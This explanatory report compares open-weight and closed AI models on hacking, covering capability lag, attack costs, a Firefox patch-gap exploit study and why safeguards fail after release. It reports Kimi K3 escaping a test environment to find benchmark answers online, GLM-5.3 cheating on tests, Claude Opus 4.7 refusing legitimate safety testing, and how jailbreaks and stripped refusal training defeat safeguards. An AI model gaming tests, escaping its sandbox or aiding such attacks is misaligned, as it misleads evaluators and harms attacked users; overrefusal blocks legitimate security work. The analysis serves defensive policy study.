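Lyptus raised GPT-5.3 Codex's time horizon to 10.5 hours, but the model completed none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's *Model Evaluation*. Irregular found that the model performed worse when it had to coordinate many steps or make time-sensitive decisions. A model with a ten-hour horizon on separate puzzles therefore may not be able to finish a ten-hour intrusion.

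Repeated attempts can also be a poor substitute for a better model on a single hard task. Anthropic had Opus 4.6 try several hundred times to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, and it succeeded twice. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times in the same experiment. If Opus 4.6 made 300 attempts, it averaged one exploit per 150. A patient attacker might accept that rate, but only if the two successes weren't confined to the easiest flaws.

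Small models fail to find some flaws even after repeated attempts. The security company AISLE had argued that small models could find the same flaws as Mythos Preview, and they did recognise one, a textbook programming error in the FreeBSD operating system. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* describes a follow-up with two harder flaws. No model identified either one in repeated trials, and most still failed when the researchers pointed them to the exact function that contained the error, a hint an attacker would not have had.

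The benefit of using more tokens may also depend on the type of task. AISI notes that METR's results suggest gains at high token budgets may not continue for all software engineering tasks. Hacking may be an exception, because a model can often check whether it succeeded and try again.

That advantage shrinks when the target can respond. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), a set of simulated networks from the Nuwa Frontier AI Safety Lab, results varied greatly from one run to the next, which would normally favour trying again. But the models also left warning signals when they faced defences. An attacker can avoid that risk only by working on a private copy of a program.

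## Comparisons of open-weight and closed models: how long the lag is

Several groups have measured how long open-weight models take to match a new closed model at hacking. For models released in 2026, most estimates fall between four and seven months. The lag was longer in 2025, and it is less clear whether it is still shrinking.

### How to measure a lag

Testers measure the lag by running an open-weight model and a series of closed models on the same tasks. They find the earliest closed model that did about as well as the open one, then subtract the release dates. GLM-5.2, for example, came out in June 2026 and did about as well on short hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out in February, so its lag was four months.

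The measured lag depends on which closed model testers match to the open-weight model. New leading closed models have appeared about every two months, so a slightly higher score can move the match to the next closed model and shorten the lag by about two months. Testers can instead fit a trend line to the closed models' scores and find the date when it passed the open-weight model's score, but then the estimate depends on the shape of the line.

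A lag measured this way applies to the day the open model comes out. The gap then widens until a better open model is released. On 15 July, the day before Moonshot launched Kimi K3, the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, which matched the frontier of February and so was five months behind. The lag at release matters more to defenders because it is their head start.

### Estimates up to GLM-5.2

Lyptus Research estimated that open-weight models were about 5.7 months behind closed ones on its 291 timed tasks, The Decoder reported. The study also found that the frontier's time horizon had doubled about every 5.7 months since 2024, so the open-weight models had about half that horizon.

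AISI based its July 2026 estimate on GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it had picked as likely leaders among open-weight models. It used 70 of the 96 short tasks in its suite so that it could compare the results with those of older models. Of these tasks, 18 suit people with a technical background but little security experience, 25 require one to three years of experience, 19 require three to ten, and eight require more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task.

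GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months before it. Both open models did worse on the cyber ranges, where GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4-Pro fell short of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier.

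AISI's estimate of four to seven months leaves out V4-Pro's result on long attacks, where the model lagged by more than seven months. AISI gives less weight to the cyber ranges that test such attacks because it has fewer of them. Its earlier estimate of six to ten months comes from internal tests.

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) combines results from several cyber benchmarks into one ability score, using the same mathematics from exam scoring as time horizons. On this scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to 91%. CAISI doesn't convert the match into months, but Opus 4.6 was released in February and GLM-5.2 in June, a lag of about four months.

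GLM-5.2 was still far behind the best closed models of the time. In CAISI's tests, it scored 21% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5 and 57% for Mythos Preview. On a set of difficult capture-the-flag puzzles, it scored 39%, compared with 71% for GPT-5.5 and 66% for Mythos Preview.

### Kimi K3

UK AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading American models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and an average of 76% for the leading American models.

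These percentages understate the difference in finished exploits, because ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress. The most serious outcome it measures is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any code on the target. K3 achieved this for none of the 41 flaws, while the leading American models achieved it for an average of 20.

On The Last Ones, the 32-step range, K3 on average reached step 17, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the leading American models step 28.5. K3 finished the range in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access.

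They gave no lag in months, but AISI's earlier results on the same range allow a rough estimate. K3, launched in July, had an average close to that of Opus 4.6, from February. But Opus 4.6 never finished the range, and the first models to finish it were from April. K3 was about five months behind if compared with Opus 4.6, and three months behind if compared with the first closed model to do at least as well, from April.

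Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that K3 was the first open-weight model Irregular had seen solve one of its long attack scenarios. GLM-5.2 had often completed the early stages but never a whole scenario. K3 solved nothing in Irregular's hardest suite, which requires models to find new flaws in real software and prove that they matter.

### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's own launch figures suggest a very short lag for GLM-5.3. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, which had come out only two months earlier, according to *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3, Edging Past Western Rivals* (2026). (Zhipu is Z.ai's name in China.) But CyberGym scores were close to the benchmark's ceiling, and GLM-5.3 was well behind GPT-5.6 Sol at developing exploits.

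In Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview and wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Mythos Preview dates from April and GLM-5.3 from August, so the lag on this reading is four months. The paper also cited a CAISI assessment of 17 September that rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model.

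The ExploitBench scores support the comparison. Z.ai measured 54% for GLM-5.3, close to the 57% that CAISI had measured for Mythos Preview. The scores may not be fully comparable, because CAISI wrote its own version of the test, on which GLM-5.2 scored three points lower than in Z.ai's results. Japan's AI Safety Institute also found that GLM-5.3 was more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing exploits, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

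Irregular found GLM-5.3 stronger than K3 on long attacks. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). Closed models had begun to make this kind of progress with GPT-5.2 in December 2025. If GPT-5.2 was the first closed model to solve a scenario, K3 reached the same point seven months later. By then, the closed model GPT-5.6 Sol had solved seven of 11 scenarios.

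Epoch AI estimated a longer lag for GLM-5.3 than Anthropic's comparison implies. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that GLM-5.3 was the top open-weight model on the Cyber ECI, Epoch AI's index of cyber benchmarks, and matched the closed frontier of six to seven months earlier. Counted back from GLM-5.3's launch, that is January or February, before Mythos Preview.

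A model that far behind can still be dangerous to a particular target. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases. Mozilla had published the fixes but had not yet delivered them to users.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

By the autumn, an open-weight model had made the same jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in the spring. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, compares the two models in its title on three new ranges with stronger security than AISI's older ones.

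*Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) compares K3.1 Pro, the open-weight model, with Mythos 5. On a small corporate network called Doing Life, K3.1 Pro completed the attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version of that network, K3.1 Pro succeeded once, while Mythos 5 came close but never finished. Neither model broke into Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range.

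Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models. The 95% confidence intervals for their true success rates on Doing Life are 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and 3% to 56% for Mythos 5, so either model could be much better than the other.

Mythos 5 came out on 9 June and K3.1 Pro on 23 October, so the lag was four and a half months, or about five if measured to the date Moonshot published the weights. This assumes that no earlier closed model would have done as well on the new ranges. If Mythos Preview would have matched these scores, the lag was about six and a half months.

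The table lists the lag estimates. Those marked "calculated" are worked out from release dates, because the tester reported a match between models or a score but didn't give the lag in months.

| Tester | Open-weight model | Test | Closed model or trend it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Models of January to September 2025 | Internal tests | Frontier models | 6 to 10 months |
| Lyptus Research | Open-weight models as a group | 291 timed tasks | Closed models as a group | 5.7 months |
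| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | 70 short tasks | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Several benchmarks combined | Opus 4.6 | 4 months (calculated) |
| UK AISI and CAISI | Kimi K3 | The Last Ones | Between Opus 4.6 and the models of April | 3 to 5 months (calculated) |
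| Irregular | Kimi K3 | First long scenario solved | GPT-5.2 | 7 months (calculated) |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.3 | CyberGym | Mythos 5 | 2 months (calculated) |
| Fasano and colleagues | GLM-5.3 | Exploit development | Mythos Preview | 4 months (calculated) |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Index of cyber benchmarks | Closed frontier | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | New cyber ranges | Mythos 5 | 4.5 to 5 months (calculated) |

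### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation in the estimated lag comes from differences in the tasks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on cyber ranges, even though the same institute ran both tests in the same month. Irregular thinks K3 falls short more in reliability and efficiency over long attacks than in security knowledge. Short tasks hardly test reliability and efficiency of that kind.

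A benchmark's age also affects how long the lag appears. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that comparing models from different periods on one fixed set of benchmarks is a mistake, because each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Open models may score near zero on a new, hard benchmark and appear far behind, while on a nearly saturated one such as CyberGym they appear to have caught up.

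Public benchmarks may understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison of general ability, found that the gap was almost twice as large on private benchmarks as on public ones. CAISI found a similar discrepancy in programming. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks, but the model scored well below even Opus 4.6 on CAISI's unpublished test.

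There is no clear sign of so large a distortion in hacking. CAISI's cyber estimate, which relies on public benchmarks, agrees with AISI's result on AISI's own short tasks. But contamination does occur. Irregular hid flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that the model drew on its memory of the original code in about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Closed models do this too, so contamination shortens the measured lag only if open models benefit more from it.

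Outright cheating could have the same effect. According to Constantin, K3 escaped a test environment to look for a benchmark's answers online. If testers miss such a case, they overestimate the model's skill.

Other choices, such as AISI's limited elicitation, make open models look weaker than they are. Some companies that host open-weight models may also run them badly, and *How far behind are open models* suggests this could inflate the measured gap. CAISI avoided this by running GLM-5.2 on its own servers and first checking that it could reproduce some of Z.ai's published scores.

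The choice of date matters little for the open model but more for the closed one. A hospital without access to Mythos Preview or Mythos 5 got no head start from either, however long the measured lag. AISI also notes that Mythos 5 is not Anthropic's most capable model. If a developer withholds a stronger model, open-weight models are further behind the best existing model than any comparison with released models can show.

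For misuse, the gap may be smaller than the table shows, because CAISI and AISI tested the closed models without their service-level safeguards. For some tasks, the open-weight model could already be the most capable one an attacker can use, even while it trails on every benchmark.

Some testers also have a commercial interest. Z.ai and Moonshot sell access to the models whose scores they publish. Anthropic competes with both, but evidence that GLM-5.3 is strong supports its case for restricting access. Although they are rivals, all three companies benefit if the lag looks short, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The finding that GLM-5.2 matches Opus 4.6 is more reliable, because two government bodies reached it with different tests.

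### What sets the lag

The lag that testers observe is shorter than differences in compute alone would suggest. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million, about a hundredth of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in one quarter of 2026. A developer with a hundredth of a rival's budget would need 24 months to match the rival's model, even if efficiency improved tenfold each year. The observed lag is less than eight months.

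Z.ai's revenue is a poor guide to its compute, because it can also spend investors' money. It listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July the market valued it at $65 billion. A follower also needs to spend less than a leader, because it knows that a result is possible, can often learn roughly how others achieved it, and has fewer failed experiments to fund.

Post-training can also shorten the lag, as it did for GLM-5.3. Z.ai produced the model from GLM-5.2 in two months, using more reinforcement learning and artificial practice environments, according to eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

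Moonshot ran a comparison that helps separate general training from training on hacking. Besides the released K3.1 Pro, it trained a version without the cuts to hacking data. Constantin reports the results on Moonshot's in-house test of exploiting real flaws:

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data cuts | 90.5% |
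| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The full version gained 57 percentage points over K3, and the released version kept 48 of them. Even measured in odds, which adjust for the compression of differences near the maximum score, the released version kept about three-quarters of the gain. Most of the new exploit skill therefore seems to have come from training that Moonshot did not classify as hacking, such as programming and long computer tasks. The company's filter may also have missed relevant material.

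The lag therefore depends partly on what developers choose to release. Moonshot could have published a stronger model in October but chose not to. The weaker model it released still matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests, and according to Moonshot, DeepSeek had a model that scored higher than this one.

### The distillation allegation

Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, has offered a different explanation for the short lag. According to The Decoder, he accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's Fable by training Kimi K3 on its best outputs. Kratsios also alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300 chips, which are subject to US export controls. If that is true, part of the explanation is that Moonshot had more compute than the export rules were meant to allow.

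The Decoder argues that K3's test results fit the accusation that it was distilled from Fable's answers. K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at developing exploits. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests about offensive hacking, so Fable's answers would contain little on the subject. A model trained on them could catch up in programming and general knowledge without learning to write exploits.

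The argument is plausible, but a company that had not yet trained its model much on hacking would get the same scores. GLM-5.2 was even weaker than K3 on ExploitBench, and Z.ai more than doubled its score in two months with further training. K3.1 Pro then made a similar gain. If Anthropic's filters worked as described, Fable's outputs could not have directly supplied much of that new skill.

The dates also limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot launched K3 37 days later, on 16 July. Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs in a late round of post-training, but it almost certainly did most of the pre-training for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, before Fable was available.

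Distillation from a filtered model should shorten the lag more in general ability than in hacking. Epoch AI's estimates fit this pattern, putting the general lag at four months in May 2026 and the cyber lag at six to seven months in October. CAISI found the opposite for Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which matched a closed model from December 2025 in general ability and one from February 2026 in hacking. The distillation accusation concerns Moonshot, not Z.ai, so CAISI's finding doesn't refute it, but the finding does show that the pattern doesn't hold for all Chinese developers.

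Benchmark scores can't show whether Moonshot distilled Fable to train K3. Account records would be much better evidence if they showed many systematic queries to Fable and linked them to Moonshot. Even proof of distillation wouldn't show how much it affected the lag. Measuring that would require training K3 again without Fable's outputs and seeing how much worse it performed.

### Is the lag still shrinking?

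The lag almost certainly fell between 2025 and the first half of 2026. AISI used a consistent method for both periods and found a lag of six to ten months in 2025 and four to seven months in 2026. The size of the fall is uncertain because the ranges overlap and the 2025 figure includes models that AISI has not named.

AISI judges that the gap "has broadly held" in the second half of 2026. K3.1 Pro's lag of four and a half to five months is within the July range. GLM-5.3's lag is at the upper end of that range by Epoch AI's estimate and at the lower end by Anthropic's comparison.

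On long attacks alone, the lag looks more like it is declining. V4-Pro was more than seven months behind on AISI's ranges in April, GLM-5.2 almost seven in June, K3 three to five in July and K3.1 Pro about five in October. Irregular also wrote that the gap on some long tasks "may be shrinking". But K3.1 Pro's result comes from new ranges, and K3's lag depends on which closed model counts as its match. Four models are too few to establish a trend when each estimate could easily be off by two months.

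Keeping the lag constant at about five months was still a considerable achievement for the open developers, because they had to reproduce the large improvement at long attacks that closed models had made in the spring. Defenders had about as much time to prepare as before, but they had to prepare for a much more capable attacker.

Zero Energy can test whether this lag will continue. The first model to solve it was OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026. If the lag stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model would first solve it between January and early April 2027. Martin reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also expects open-weight models to catch up at some point in 2027 with the best closed models of late 2026.

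## Tests of what an open-weight model costs to use and whether its safeguards hold

An attacker who waits a few months for an open-weight model still has to pay to run it and get past any safeguards left in it. In published tests, the running costs have been low, and the remaining safeguards have stopped very little of the hacking work.

### What a run costs

AISI's July 2026 comparison priced a 100-million-token run on a cyber range at the rates developers advertised for their own services. The run cost AISI roughly $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, compared with an estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for DeepSeek V4-Pro. AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies, so its actual costs for them may have differed. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) also put GLM-5.2's running cost at about half that of its closed rivals.

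A model with a lower price per token can lose that advantage if it uses more tokens. AISI therefore also compared costs on short tasks, counting only the tasks that both models in a pair solved every time.

| Comparison | 100-million-token run | Solved short task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 against GLM-5.2 | $85 against $46 (1.8 times) | $15.17 against $6.12 (2.5 times) |
| Opus 4.5 against DeepSeek V4-Pro | $85 against $1.19 (71 times) | $12.50 against $0.28 (45 times) |

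GLM-5.2's cost advantage over Opus 4.6 is larger per task than per token, so it probably used fewer tokens. V4-Pro's cost advantage is smaller per task than per token, which suggests that it used more tokens than Opus 4.6. These tasks were easy for the models, and the comparison may not hold for harder ones.

The cyber range prices are per attempt, and most attempts failed. GLM-5.2 typically stalled around step 11 of 32 on The Last Ones, and V4-Pro did not get as far. An attacker could buy 71 runs of V4-Pro for the price of one Opus run, but the lower price helps only if V4-Pro has some chance of finishing.

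Kimi K3.1 Pro finished some of AISI's newer ranges, and AISI put the cost at about $42 per successful attack, as Martin reported. Faisal (2026), in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests*, explains that this was the cost of using a hosted copy, with a cap of 200 million tokens per attempt. On the easier range, Doing Life, the model started inside a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and had to complete a 23-step attack.

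The $42 is an average over successful runs, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos* (2026), but an attacker also pays for failed runs. K3.1 Pro succeeded in three of ten attempts on Doing Life and one of ten on the harder version. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, each success cost about $140 on Doing Life and $420 on the harder version. Failed attempts may well cost more, because a stuck model can keep going until it reaches the cap. With only ten attempts, the Doing Life result is consistent with a true success rate anywhere between 7% and 65%, which gives a cost per success of roughly $65 to $600.

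A single criminal could afford even the top of that price range. But the low price applies only to networks the model can break into. K3.1 Pro failed all 12 of its attempts on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, so no open-weight model has succeeded there at any budget tested so far. GPT-6.2 Astra, a closed model, succeeded for a median of $168. None of the ranges had active defenders, and on a real network a failed attempt can lose the attacker their access as well as their money.

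### Renting a hosted copy or running one privately

All these prices are for hosted copies, which a company runs on its own chips. The attacker sends requests to the company and pays by the token. The attacker needs an account but no special hardware, and the company can read the requests.

Running a private copy avoids that, but the largest models need a lot of equipment. K3.1 Pro uses only about 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token. This reduces calculation but not memory, because the next token may need a different part of the model. GLM-5.3 is much smaller, with 320 billion parameters according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*.

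The table shows how much memory the weights take up and how many Nvidia H200 data-centre chips, with 141 gigabytes each, would hold them.

| Model | Memory at one byte per parameter | H200 chips | Memory at half a byte | H200 chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2,800 GB | 20 | 1,400 GB | 10 |
| GLM-5.3 | 320 GB | 3 | 160 GB | 2 |
| A model with 30 billion parameters | 30 GB | 1 | 15 GB | 1 |

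These are minimums, because the model also needs working memory for the text it is processing. One byte per parameter is a realistic setting. CAISI used it for GLM-5.2, on rented H200s and two newer kinds of Nvidia chip, and still reproduced scores that Z.ai had published. Using half a byte usually reduces accuracy somewhat.

Cloud companies rent these chips by the hour, usually in servers of eight, so nobody has to buy them. K3.1 Pro would need three servers, or 24 chips, which would cost $72 an hour at an illustrative price of $3 per chip. A ten-hour attack would then cost $720, about 17 times the $42 that AISI's successful runs cost. Hosted copies are cheaper because the host serves many customers on the same chips at once. A criminal group running dozens of simultaneous attacks could share chips in the same way, so running the model privately makes more sense for a large operation than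 for a lone amateur.

Someone with a powerful workstation and plenty of ordinary memory could also run K3.1 Pro, but slowly. For each token the model writes, the computer must read about 104 gigabytes of parameters, stored at one byte each. With memory that delivers 500 gigabytes a second, the model would write fewer than five tokens a second and take more than two days to write a million. At that speed, exploits for a flaw about to be patched would often come too late.

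GLM-5.3 is more practical for private use because it fits comfortably on one rented server. A model with 30 billion parameters fits on a gaming graphics card when stored at half a byte per parameter. The small models that SRLabs and AISLE tested found some flaws but missed harder ones. Neither AISI nor Irregular has published a test in which a model of this size succeeded at a long intrusion.

Hardware is therefore an obstacle to running the strongest open-weight model privately, but it hardly matters to an attacker willing to use a hosted copy. In that case, it matters whether hosting companies notice what their customers are doing, and they have not intervened in the tests so far.

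### The patch-gap study

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested what an attacker with a modest budget could do with GLM-5.3 against a real product, the Firefox browser. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits before users receive an update* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) looks at Firefox's patch gap, the time between Mozilla publishing a security fix in the browser's source code and users receiving it.

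The model had up to 48 hours per attempt and could use only information that was public when each version came out. It produced a working exploit for each of the six versions that Mozilla released between 17 September and 26 October. An attacker could have stolen files, including saved passwords, from the computer of anyone who opened the attacker's web page. The fastest attempt took 12 hours, and each success cost about $1,000 in computing.

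Attackers have to build exploits quickly because browsers change quickly. Six versions in 40 days is one every 6.7 days, so an exploit finished in 12 to 48 hours would have worked for roughly five or six more days, and longer against people who update late. The attacker would then need another. At $1,000 per exploit and one new version a week, keeping up for a year would cost about $52,000. Such a short-lived exploit suits a criminal who already has a target better than one who wants a lasting tool.

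The first exploit cost far more than the sixth. Ament and colleagues spent over $100,000 on their Firefox research, including preliminary tests and work on a realistic offline copy of the environment. Spread over six versions, that is at least $17,000 each. An attacker would probably spend less, since Epoch AI was also paying to find out whether the attack could work at all. But the $1,000 figure is the cost for someone who already has a working set-up. The experiment was designed to imitate an "unsophisticated hacker", and that description fits the instructions given to the model better than it fits the research team that developed them.

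The six successes are also weaker evidence than successes against six unrelated targets would be, because consecutive versions of one browser share most of their code. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026) reports that every success against the most recent versions depended partly on the same unpublished flaw, which the model found again in each attempt. Epoch AI reported that flaw to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159.0 on 27 October. The researchers expect the fix to make attacks of this kind considerably harder, but have not established whether similar attacks would work on the new version.

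Against Google's Chrome browser, the same approach failed after about $100,000 of computing. Epoch AI does not treat this as good evidence that Chrome is safe, because a stronger open-weight model or better instructions might succeed. It named K3.1 Pro, whose weights had not yet been released, as a candidate. The failure does show that attacking a then-current version of Chrome with this model would have cost far more that month than the few thousand dollars a poor attacker might have.

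Anthropic's tests produced a much smaller figure for Chrome. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3* (2026), a French news summary written by AI agents, reports that GLM-5.3 Flash, a lighter version of the model, assembled a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices. The figures conflict only if both tests began from the same point. ExploitBench, for example, gives the model a known flaw in a component of Chrome and an unpatched copy to attack. That is far easier than finding a way into the current version, so a price from that kind of test is weak evidence of what it costs to attack an up-to-date browser.

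The patch-gap study covers only one part of a crime, developing the exploit. A real attacker also has to bring victims to the page before the next update, keep browser warnings and security software from blocking it, and turn stolen passwords into money. The $1,000 doesn't include the effort these steps take, but some criminal groups already do them routinely. Such a group would gain a good deal if it lacked only the exploit, much more than an amateur who couldn't do the other steps either.

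Firefox may also be a relatively favourable case for defenders, because most of its users get updates within days. KIberblick notes that Epoch AI worries more about router firmware and phone operating systems, where updates often take weeks or months. An exploit for one of those could stay useful for much longer, so an attacker would get more use out of the same $1,000. However, nobody has shown that GLM-5.3 could produce such an exploit at that price.

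Keeping the source code private protects software less than it used to. Anthropic showed that Mythos could work out what Windows security updates fixed without the source code. Ament and colleagues had not tested whether open-weight models could do this, but expected the threat to grow. They recommend that developers keep each fix private until it is ready to ship, then deliver it to users faster. Firefox and Chrome now update weekly, which may still be too slow when building an exploit takes less than two days.

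### Protections that end with release

In these experiments, Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI met no refusals from GLM-5.3 and no blocks from any company that hosted it, including Z.ai. They wrote that, apart from being presented as a security exercise, their activity was indistinguishable from a real attacker's. Companies that host a model can still filter and monitor its use, so either these companies had no safeguards that covered this work, or their safeguards did not react.

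The missing response matters because only hosting can keep such protections in place after open-weight release. CAISI distinguishes system-level safeguards, which are software around the model, such as a filter that checks requests, from model-level safeguards, which are in the weights because the model was trained to refuse. The table applies this distinction to the main protections and to the filtering of training data.

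| Protection | Where it works | What happens when the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Screening of requests and answers | Around the model | Continues only where a host chooses to run it |
| Monitoring for misuse | Around the model | Continues only where a host chooses to run it |
| Account bans and identity checks | At the service | The banned user can go to another host or run a copy |
| Repairs to weak safeguards | At the service or in a new version | Old copies stay as they were |
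| Withdrawal of the model | At the service | Impossible |
| Refusal training | In the weights | Remains, but users can often reverse it |
| Filtering of training data | In the weights | Remains until someone teaches the missing material |

Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks and added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, according to *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026). Only the training came with the weights, so the screening and monitoring cover only Z.ai's own customers unless another host installs similar systems.

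Whoever hosts an open-weight model can choose to add a safety filter. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes Shieldstral, a small open-weight model from the French company Mistral that checks text and images against rules written in plain language. A bank that offers its staff an open-weight assistant has good reason to add a filter like that, but an attacker running a private copy does not.

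Closed models' safeguards also fail. A universal jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards on many subjects, and Far.ai, a nonprofit, discovered hundreds that worked on Grok 4.5, from xAI, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, from Google. But once xAI and Google know about a weakness, they can fix it for every customer, whereas a fix to an open-weight model reaches only the people who choose to download it.

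### How often the models refuse

The clearest test of refusals is CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2, because it used two very different kinds of request. For the first kind, CAISI sent 30 single requests for help with attacks, each with a clearly stated malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 published jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed, so the refusal training had a real effect.

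In the second test, CAISI gave GLM-5.2 ten exploit-development tasks, in which it could work for up to 300 turns, and it refused none. Ten tasks are a small sample, and a model that refused a quarter of such tasks would still refuse none of the ten about 6% of the time. But the contrast with the first test is large. The model seems to refuse when a request openly states a bad purpose, and exploit development doesn't imply one, since defenders do it too.

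SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, found the same pattern when it gave GLM-5.2 offensive cyber tasks and biology tasks that could also have harmful uses. The model refused none of them, The Next Web reports. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test. Such strictness also hinders legitimate work like SaferAI's. Hugging Face had the same problem when American models declined to help it investigate a breach.

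| Tester | Model | What the tester asked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | Occasional refusals, which did not prevent the test |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 30 openly malicious requests | Refused most |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | 10 exploit-development tasks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | GLM-5.2 | Offensive cyber and biology tasks | Refused none |
| SaferAI | Claude Opus 4.7 | Offensive cyber tasks | Refused too often for SaferAI to finish |
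| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 | Patch-gap study | No refusals or blocks |
| Anthropic | GLM-5.3 | Simulated misuse | Safeguards failed 64% to 100% of the time |
| Anthropic | Claude models with safeguards | The same simulated misuse | Safeguards held every time |
| AISI | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Cyber ranges | Refused none |

The Anthropic rows come from Fasano and colleagues, who measured how often simple attempts to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards worked. Anthropic sells a competing product and chose the methods, so the perfect score for its own models deserves some caution. A developer has usually fixed the weaknesses it knows about, but outsiders may know others. The high failure rate of GLM-5.3's safeguards is easier to accept, because Epoch AI had a similar experience and Le Fil IA reports that CAISI confirmed Anthropic's conclusions in its own tests.

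K3.1 Pro refused none of AISI's cyber tasks, so AISI did not have to modify the model or use a jailbreak to get past its safeguards. Faisal notes that AISI used a hosted copy of K3.1 Pro as released but tested Mythos 5 with safeguards switched off. An ordinary customer would therefore have got the tested performance from K3.1 Pro but not from Mythos 5.

All these figures probably understate how easily someone could misuse an open-weight model. CAISI treats its refusal results as a lower bound because it tested the model with its refusal training in place. Once one person has removed that training and published the altered model, others can download it. Altered versions of GLM-5.3 were circulating online by the end of September, according to Le Fil IA.

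Better refusal training would still help against people who type a malicious request into a hosted chatbot and give up when it declines, and GLM-5.2 refuses most of them. But it is unlikely to stop an attacker who can manage a long intrusion, even with a model doing most of the work, because someone else has already removed the model's refusals.

### Filtering the training data

In data filtering, the developer removes material about dangerous subjects from the training data, so the model never learns it. If this works, removing the model's refusals is not enough to give it the dangerous ability.

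Moonshot used this approach for K3.1 Pro and announced that the model's hacking ability had been reduced, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). On the company's unpublished exploit test, the released version solved 81.0% of tasks and the unfiltered version 90.5%. Filtering thus doubled the failure rate from 9.5% to 19.0%, but that would make little difference to an attacker who can try again.

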